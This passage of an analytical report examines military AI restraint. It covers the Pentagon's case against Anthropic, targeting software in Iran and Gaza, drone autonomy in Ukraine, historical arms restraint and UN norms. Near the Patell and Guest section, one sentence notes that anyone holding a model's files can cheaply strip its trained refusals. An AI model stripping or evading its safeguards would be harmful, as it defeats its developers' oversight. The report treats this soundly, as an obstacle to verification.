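The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa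 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, seeing no broadly significant legal question in the case (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by late November. Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

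### What is known about AI in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. The US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Whether Claude was among these tools is less certain. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, writes that Claude remained "deeply embedded in targeting operations" despite the ban, and sees this as a sign of how much the Pentagon depends on private companies. Press reports also made this claim, but relied on unnamed sources. It is plausible, since Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. But that description could mean anything from summarising reports to ranking targets, and the Pentagon has not published what the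 model did.

It also hasn't published error rates, the number of targets that software suggested or the time people spent checking them. US Central Command said that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many of the targets long before, and several teams could work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone took to approve a target. Without the unpublished figures, outsiders can't assess the statement that humans decided, which would be true whether a team spent an hour on each target or clicked through a list.

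Also on the first day, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that a preliminary military inquiry blamed an American strike that relied on outdated target data. No public evidence shows that AI selected the school. But software that ranks targets would carry over such an error from its database, and the civilian-harm programme was meant to support the kind of slow work needed to find it.

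### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Much of what outsiders know about Israeli targeting software comes from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published their accounts in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely a person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

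According to these officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its use on a large scale. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

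If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight hours a day could have approved every name in 26 days. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so the number of deaths cannot be calculated from these figures.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and check it against international law and the army's rules.

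Some on-the-record evidence fits this denial poorly. *The Guardian* reported that a colonel who led data science at the intelligence Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find members of armed groups in Gaza, in a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. He too insisted that people made the decisions. The military had also publicly praised another system, the Gospel, for producing targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army once came up with 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 in a single day. None of this confirms the 10% or 20-second figures, which still rest on anonymous testimony.

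If the officers are right, the army tested its system before relying on it, as the self-interest argument predicts. It then accepted an error rate that it would hardly have tolerated for its own soldiers. After the Patriot friendly-fire accidents of 2003, a Pentagon advisory board called for more operator control. The armies and weapons differed, but the contrast fits the argument that armed forces are more careful when their own side bears the harm.

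The looser limits on civilian deaths were a human decision. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said they remained lawful. Legal limits existed, but within hours of the attack they restrained the military less. AI removed a different, unintended limit, since an army that can find only 50 targets a year has to stop when it runs out.

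A supplier again imposed the clearest outside limit. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and months of protests by its employees had given the company its own reason to enforce those terms.

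### Ukraine and Russia: autonomy against jamming

In Ukraine, radio jamming created the pressure to automate. A pilot steers a small attack drone by video, and jamming cuts the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres, where defences are densest. Both armies tried trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which prevents jamming but can snag or break.

Horowitz calls the alternative last-mile autonomy. The pilot flies the drone towards a target, and if the signal drops, onboard software tracks the target and completes the attack. Some versions carry a library of objects they are allowed to hit. Horowitz considers this autonomy necessary for armed forces fighting under heavy jamming.

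Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed Ukrainian officials and developers for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would use about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. These numbers come from people who are selling products or trying to win the war, and nobody has checked them independently, but an improvement half as large would still persuade most commanders.

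Drones are known to guide themselves in the final approach to a target, but the routine use of drones that find their own targets has not been established. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had already attacked without a human operator on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of a captured Russian drone, the V2U, which carried a small commercial computer, and said that it could search for and select targets by itself. Both claims come from parties with an interest in them, and a recovered computer can show what a drone might be capable of but not who chose the target on a particular flight.

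Technical limits explain much of the remaining caution. The two armies use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks, so a drone whose software recognises T-72s may well hit one from its own side. Having a human pick the target before the software takes over solves most of that problem. Self-interest therefore supports human control, at least near the front line, where friendly troops are close by. Deep in enemy territory, a mistake cannot hit friendly troops, so an army has less reason to wait for a better classifier.

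Human control of drones did not protect civilians in Kherson. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had used short-range drones to attack civilians along the Dnipro river, and that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. Reliable drones under close human control made these attacks possible, with operators watching their victims on video.

The war has therefore quickly eroded one kind of restraint. Once jamming made human steering fail in the last kilometre, neither army spent much time debating whether drones should steer themselves there. A person still chooses the target, and so far this restraint has put the attacker at little disadvantage. The disadvantage will grow as jamming reaches further from the front and drones have to fly longer without a link to their operators.

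### Caution in China

China is the best case for restraint without outside pressure. Articles by Chinese specialists that CSET reviewed describe poor data, vulnerable networks and immature testing methods, and some of the writers doubt whether commanders could trust the results. Commentaries in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, have argued that AI should assist commanders rather than replace them.

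The PLA serves the Communist Party, which demands obedience above all, so a weapon that acts unpredictably threatens the party's control as well as the battle plan. But the same system of government also creates a temptation to rely on AI. Official Chinese military writings complain of "five incapables" among officers, who supposedly cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Xi Jinping has also removed many of his most senior generals. A leader who thinks so little of his officers might come to prefer software, as Horowitz warned of autocrats in general.

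The PLA's practice may differ from what its specialists write. An engineer who stresses a shortage of good data may be asking for a bigger budget, and the PLA has been requesting AI for tactical decisions such as targeting. Its caution has also never been tested in war. In a fight over Taiwan, both sides would try to jam each other's communications across a wide stretch of sea, which would give Chinese commanders the same reason as Ukrainian and Russian ones to let their weapons continue without human control.

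## What has unilateral restraint achieved with earlier weapons?

Armed forces have not used modern AI long enough to show whether the limits they set on themselves will last. Earlier weapons provide a century of evidence, including from wars that tested such limits. The most useful cases are those in which a state at war had an interest in using a weapon despite a norm against it, because the weapon would have helped and the victim could not retaliate. If the state still held back, something other than fear of retaliation must have influenced it.

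### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) lists two types of lethal agent, three types of incapacitating agent and two anti-crop weapons in the American arsenal.

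Self-interest explains much of the decision. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of the programme, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says the National Security Council then overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary, though the foundation has an interest in protecting Nixon's reputation. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so the United States stood to lose if poorer countries followed its example and built biological arsenals.

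Norms also played a part. Scientists had campaigned against the programme, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had brought protests at home and abroad. The weapons also had military potential, since American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect animals many kilometres downwind. But the National Security Archive points out that neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so they probably didn't think they had given up much.

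The decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but in 1973 set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became the centre of a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

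Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The United States really had stopped, but neither it nor the Soviet Union could see what the other was doing.

The United States kept to its renunciation of biological weapons for decades while the Soviet Union cheated, because the cheating did the country little harm as long as it had nuclear weapons. Most other countries never built biological weapons. The renunciation therefore helped to spread a norm, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, the state whose restraint mattered most to Washington.

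### Poison gas in the Second World War

Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War and never used them against each other in battle. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, though many of the countries that joined reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Revulsion at gas cannot explain Germany's restraint, because the Nazis used it to murder millions of people in their camps.

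The simplest explanation is deterrence, since each country could have gassed the other's cities. States did use gas against victims who could not retaliate with it. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had joined the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used it in China. Deterrence also depended partly on a mistaken belief. Only Germany had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than older gases, but its experts suspected that the Allies had them too.

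In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on military culture. Gas did not suit the fast-moving war the German army had trained for, and British officers had little interest in it. Neither army prepared seriously to use gas first, so political leaders who asked about it heard mostly objections.

Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the fear of gas itself needs explaining. Both countries also feared having their cities bombed, but they bombed each other anyway. He traces the special status of gas to an 1899 international declaration that banned gas shells before any army had used them. The ban gradually became a mark of how "civilised" states were supposed to fight each other, which may be why it did so little to protect Ethiopians and Chinese.

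In July 1944, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas against Germany and told them it was absurd to bring morality into it. They advised against using gas, mainly because it would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced but gave up, complaining that he could not defy "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He thus expected moral as well as military opposition, but it is hard to say whether moral opposition alone would have stopped him, especially since Britain had planned in 1940 to use gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed.

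The cases of Ethiopia and China suggest that deterrence was the most important of these causes. Deterrence explains American restraint against Japan less well, because by 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate and the United States still did not use gas. But American planners were considering using gas in the invasion of Japan when the war ended.

### Submarines and the bombing of cities

Other limits from the same period collapsed. A 1936 protocol barred submarines, with few exceptions, from sinking a merchant ship until its crew and passengers were in a place of safety. Germany joined that year. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, against Hitler's orders, and killed more than 100 people. Germany then loosened its rules step by step, and within a year its submarines were allowed to sink almost any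 ship around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The rule was clear and anyone could see a breach, but following it took away most of a submarine's advantage. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was an easy target, particularly after Britain armed its merchant ships, and submarines had no room for survivors.

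The limit on bombing was vaguer. President Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the warring countries on 1 September 1939 not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam in May 1940. Britain and Germany still mostly spared each other's cities until 24 August, when German aircraft bombed central London, apparently because they had lost their way. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and in September Germany began months of raids on London.

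Poor technology helped end this limit. In 1941, a British study of aerial photographs found that only one in three of the bombers thought to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Bombers this inaccurate could not reliably keep a promise to hit only military targets, and the victims could not tell an accident from a change of policy. In 1942, Britain made the morale of German civilians an official target.

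Legro's argument fits these cases well. Armed forces gave up the limits that stood in the way of their preferred method of fighting. The German navy had built its plans around submarines, and the Royal Air Force saw bombing as its main purpose, but neither country's army cared much about gas.

### Nuclear weapons: taboo or tradition?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence cannot fully explain this, because nuclear states have also held back against enemies who could not retaliate. The United States held back during the roughly ten years when it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage over the Soviet Union. It did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where it dropped conventional bombs with the combined force of dozens of Hiroshima bombs, or against Iraq in 1991. Britain did not use them against Argentina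 in the Falklands. Tannenwald concludes that a taboo developed that made nuclear weapons seem illegitimate.

Leaders felt such a constraint early on. At a meeting in March 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. This is good evidence that a norm existed and constrained them, but it also suggests that they did not share it.

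T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers "tradition" because leaders have repeatedly considered using nuclear weapons, which they would hardly do if their use were unthinkable. In his account, states hold back largely out of self-interest, because using the weapons would ruin their reputation and set a precedent others might follow. Such a tradition lasts only while leaders expect breaking it to harm their interests.

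Military usefulness also complicates Tannenwald's cases. During the Vietnam War, scientists who studied the possible use of nuclear weapons there for the Pentagon found few suitable targets, and warned that American bases would be very vulnerable if the enemy obtained such weapons. A government may decline to use a weapon because it is unsuitable, even if it has no taboo against using it.

### What the survey experiments found

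*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tried to separate the two explanations by experiment. Americans read an invented news story in which the United States could destroy a terrorist nuclear weapons laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The researchers varied each option's chance of success. When both were equally likely to work, roughly a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to work, about half did. If nuclear weapons had been taboo for most of these people, their answers should have depended much less on the odds. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which seems closer to Paul's tradition.

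*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, published by Sagan and Valentino in 2017, used a harsher scenario that recreated the American choice of 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or attack the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. In July 2015, the researchers surveyed a representative sample about three versions of the attack.

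| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | less than half |

The two percentages come from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. War on the Rocks reports that respondents thought only the deadliest version was worse than the invasion. The first two rows are the best measure of a nuclear taboo because they differ only in the weapon. The nuclear label lowered support by about 11 percentage points, so there is some aversion, but it is small.

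Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports the best-known finding, that 60% of respondents would approve of killing two million Iranians. That is the share who would support the president after he had chosen the strike, including some who would have preferred the invasion. It shows how weakly public opinion might restrain a president, as Sagan and Valentino conclude, but it exaggerates how many people want such an attack.

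Other scholars dispute the method. A researcher who replicated the Iran study rejects its conclusion outright in *Americans “Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians”?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019). Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that invented scenarios have no real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a later article in *International Organization*, calls the evidence from such research impressive but contested and criticises the theory behind it.

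A more basic limitation is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The taboo could be strong among officials and officers even if most voters lacked it. The experiments weaken one version of Tannenwald's argument, in which voters would punish a president who broke the taboo, but they provide much less evidence about why Eisenhower held back.

### A pledge not to test weapons against satellites

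In April 2022, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth at satellites. It was the first country to do so, and no international law prohibits such tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites the previous November, creating more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track. A Chinese test in 2007 had created more than 3,500, and over 2,500 of these were still in orbit 18 years later.

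By January 2025, 37 other countries had joined the United States in promising not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) reports that Canada was the first to follow, and that New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea did so within the next six months. The promise spread quickly for a new norm. But only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever conducted such tests, and the other three did not join, so all 37 countries that followed the United States were giving up something they had never done.

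The UN vote followed the same pattern. SpaceNews (2023) reports that in December 2022, 155 countries supported a resolution calling on states to make the promise. Nine voted against, including China and Russia, and nine abstained, including India. Only about a quarter as many countries have made the promise themselves.

The pledge suited American interests, and the Pentagon strongly supported it. The United States depends heavily on satellites, and debris threatens them no matter who created it. The Secure World Foundation, which campaigns for the pledge, argues that anti-satellite missiles have little military value because the victim knows immediately who fired, and because destroying one satellite achieves less as countries spread the work across large networks. The pledge covers only tests, so the United States may still develop the missiles and use them in a war.

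None of the other three countries is known to have carried out another destructive test in the three years after the pledge. This is encouraging but proves little. States destroyed satellites with missiles four times between 2007 and 2021. At that rate, there would be about a 45% chance of three years without a destructive test even if nobody had made a pledge.

### When does restraint spread, and would it with AI?

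| Limit | Value of breaking it | Could rivals see a breach? | Could the victim reply in kind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons | Low, in American eyes | Hardly | Not the United States after its renunciation | Most states complied, the Soviet Union cheated |
| No gas between Britain and Germany | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Held |
| No gas in Ethiopia and China | Moderate | Yes | No | Broken |
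| Warning before sinking merchant ships | High | Yes | Britain had few German ships to sink | Broken within months |
| No bombing of cities | High, in airmen's eyes | Yes, but not whether it was deliberate | Yes | Broken within a year |
| No use of nuclear weapons | Varied | Yes | Often not | Held since 1945 |
| No destructive satellite tests | Low | Yes | Yes | 38 states promised, three of the four testers did not |

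Across the seven cases, restraint goes most consistently with low military value, though seven cases are too few for firm conclusions and a weapon's value is easier to judge afterwards than beforehand. The threat of retaliation probably prevented gas attacks between Britain and Germany, but it did not stop them from bombing each other's cities, and states have refrained from using nuclear weapons even where nobody could retaliate. The visibility of breaches did not stop the submarine war, but it determined whether a breach became known within hours or, as with Biopreparat, after more than a decade.

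Only a few uses of military AI meet the condition of low value. Most governments see little to gain from letting software launch nuclear weapons, so a limit on that use resembles the satellite pledge. Targeting software and drones that guide themselves through jamming are more like submarines in 1939, because they offer a large advantage and armed forces are building their plans around them.

Compliance is even harder to see with AI than with biological weapons. The use of nuclear weapons or gas is unmistakable, but a drone strike looks the same whether the drone or a person chose the target.

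Even if a breach were discovered, retaliating in kind would be a poor punishment, because a military that drops its own limits on AI usually already expects its rival to do the same. Germany, by contrast, had reason to fear British gas.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling added a further condition, that the limit be simple. Enemies can agree on "no gas" without talking, while "some gas" raises the question of how much, where and against whom. "No AI" would be equally simple, but no major power would accept it. The American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is closer to "some gas". A simple limit on something visible, such as a pledge to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft, would be more promising, because other countries can photograph a bomber and see whether it has a cockpit. But Russia's interest in such aircraft suggests that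 it might stay out, as it did with the satellite pledge.

### Promising not to exploit an AI advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose a different kind of unilateral restraint. They worry that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from developing AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. Under their proposal, the United States could keep developing such AI but would have to convince rivals that it would not use it to threaten their survival.

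That promise is hard to make believable for two reasons. First, AI might make the United States so powerful that penalties that would deter it today no longer matter. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Second, a government that sincerely means to hold back may change its mind, or lose an election to people who never agreed. They call this the type shift problem.

The paper tests possible signals in a simple model. A rival does not know whether the American government is restrained or aggressive, and must decide whether to attack before the AI is ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 30 in a preventive war, and that dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend 20 on a gesture of goodwill to avoid losing 30 in a war. An aggressive government would have even more reason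 to spend the 20, since it expects to end up with 80. Because both types would make the gesture, the rival cannot use it to tell them apart.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 100 in this example. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power left to do so.

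Reassurance is more likely to work if the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose the rival would lose 90 if it were dominated, and so attacks only if it puts the risk of that above one in three. It thinks there is a 70% chance that such dominance is technically possible, an 80% chance that the United States would achieve it first and a 75% chance that the United States would then exploit it. Multiplied together, these put the risk at 42%, so the rival attacks. If American reassurance lowered the last figure to 55%, the risk would fall to 31% and the rival would hold back. A rival that was certain of the first two points would need much more reassurance, enough to lower the last figure to about 33%. Patell and Guest consider uncertainty the realistic case, and this is the strongest part of their argument.

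Some of their measures are fairly ordinary, such as Congress requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, or developers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Others are far more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it broke its word. It could also build weapons that physically cannot fire until an enemy attacks. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

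A rival would also have to check that the American systems it can see either cannot help with an attack or would refuse to, and that there are no others in a secret data centre. Anyone who holds a model's underlying files can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so even an honest inspection could soon be out of date.

The record with earlier weapons makes the proposal look even harder. Restraint spread most easily where states gave up little, but a promise to give up little is weak evidence of good intentions. Nixon closed an active biological weapons programme, and the Soviet Union still suspected a trick. The satellite pledge shows how quickly a government's attitude can change. Three years after the United States set out to lead on responsible behaviour in space, it was opposing basic UN resolutions on space security and planning to put interceptors in orbit, according to Raju (2026),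 in *Space security governance*. Chinese officials who wonder what a future American government would do with a decisive lead in AI could point to this reversal.

Attempts to reassure rivals can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to reaffirm a commitment to restraint, rivals might take the revision as a sign that the United States had discovered a new military use for AI.

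## What do non-binding international norms on military AI change?

When a state limits its own military AI, it words the limit itself, and other governments have to guess what the limit covers and how long it will last. Since 2023, groups of governments have tried to agree on shared wording. None of their texts is legally binding or provides for inspections, so they can affect armed forces only indirectly.

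### Four texts in three years

The United States announced its Political Declaration in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and published the final version that November. Its ten measures begin with armed forces, which should adopt principles for responsible AI and take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of it lawful. Senior officials should oversee the applications with the most serious consequences. Developers should take appropriate care, try to reduce unintended bias, and document their methods and data so that defence staff can audit them. Each system should have a clearly defined purpose, and its users should understand its limits well enough to resist automation bias. Armed forces should test each system rigorously throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

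Much of the declaration comes from the Pentagon's own directive and ethical principles. It lets each government decide what care or testing is "appropriate", bans no weapon, and does not require states to report what they have done. The February draft said that humans should keep control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

The REAIM summits produced broader texts. In The Hague, governments stressed that humans remain responsible when armed forces use AI, and invited each other to write national strategies. The Seoul text restored the sentence on nuclear weapons and added that states need to prevent AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction. The 20 principles from A Coruña cover clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also encourage states to share information about their oversight, where national security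 allows.

| Text | Endorsed by | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel; Russia was not invited |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | About 60 states | China and Russia |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states at the summit | The United States and China |

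Israel and Russia did not sign the A Coruña text either, according to Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

The Dutch defence minister blamed a prisoner's dilemma for the low number of signatures at A Coruña. Horowitz and Kahn argue instead that governments were unsure of their relations with the Trump administration and hesitated to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. The United States and China had also sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. This political explanation fits the numbers better, because the texts had never required states to give up much. If fear of falling behind a rival had been the main obstacle, it should have kept more states from signing in 2024 as well.

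### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, but the votes show which governments want rules. Resolutions on autonomous weapons usually pass first through the First Committee, the disarmament committee, where every member state can vote. The figures below come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch (2024), and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and, for 2026, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

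| Vote | In favour | What the resolution called for |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | A report on states' views |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | A new forum for talks at the UN |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | Finishing the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | Negotiating an agreement |

Support has barely changed even though the requests have grown stronger, which suggests that most of these governments want more than a discussion. But the countries that would have to give up the most did not support the first resolution. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained.

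The General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in general in December 2025, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but this time it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against. China neither voted against it nor abstained. The resolution provided for informal talks in Geneva, and the Dutch delegate who introduced it said that its sponsors assumed no fixed endpoint. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected that the resolution might lead towards a global system of governance, so its opposition was more to what might follow than to the text itself.

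A country's vote can also be a poor guide to its conduct. In the same session, 118 countries voted for a resolution demanding human control over the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, though all three have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. They may have objected because the resolution tied this demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which none of them is planning.

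### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In November 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Human Rights Watch reports. This let the group discuss the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

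On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken it. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that a review conference in November open negotiations on rules.

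The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to that. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) adds that the experts may also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement, though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which supports a treaty, said members were putting off the decision for two more years.

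The experts can now draft a whole agreement instead of a list of elements, and a treaty is still an option. But a single country can still block them in 2028, and none of the main opponents has promised to accept binding rules.

### How could a norm without enforcement change anything?

A shared definition makes it harder for a state to make a promise that sounds strict but doesn't restrict it. In 2018 China said at the Geneva talks that a weapon should count as a lethal autonomous weapon only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started and it could learn to do things its makers had not expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it without giving anything up. If governments agree on a broader definition, outsiders can compare it with the drones that states buy.

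A shared expectation can also discourage carelessness. The invented force from earlier gains 10 by fielding an untested targeting system early and bears 6 of the expected harm, so it comes out ahead by 4. Suppose its allies expect every force to test such systems and share less intelligence with any that doesn't. If they always notice skipped tests, a penalty of 5 is enough to make the force wait. If they notice only one time in four, the penalty must exceed 16, which is more than the force gains by fielding the system early.

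The existing texts do little to help allies notice when a government fails to test its systems properly. The Political Declaration requires no reports, and the A Coruña principle on sharing information lets a government withhold whatever it considers sensitive. Allies would also have to be willing to quarrel with that government to penalize it, and few would risk that with the United States.

Armed forces also copy each other's procedures without the threat of punishment. In 2021, for example, NATO adopted six principles for AI that closely resemble the Pentagon's. A small defence ministry that buys its first targeting software may have nobody who knows how to test it, so a ready-made list of checks saves effort. The ministry would probably follow much of the advice even if no other country did, because it wants its software to work.

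Finally, a norm gives domestic critics a standard they can hold their government to. In December 2023 a committee of Britain's House of Lords criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one. The government declined, but it had to explain its refusal in public. Russian and Chinese critics have far less chance of getting an answer, so this pressure works mainly on democracies.

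### Did governments change their procedures?

Some governments that endorsed the Political Declaration have since written new rules. Japan endorsed it in 2023, and in June 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines for developing equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects by risk and put the riskier ones through legal and technical reviews. The guidelines rule out lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement. In November 2024 Britain issued detailed rules that require the main parts of its defence ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI.

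Both sets of rules resemble the declaration, but that doesn't prove that it caused them. Britain had published its policy on military AI in 2022, before the declaration existed, and Japan had said for years that it would not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Similar governments may have reached similar conclusions independently. Evidence that officials delayed or cancelled a project because it fell short of the declaration would be much stronger.

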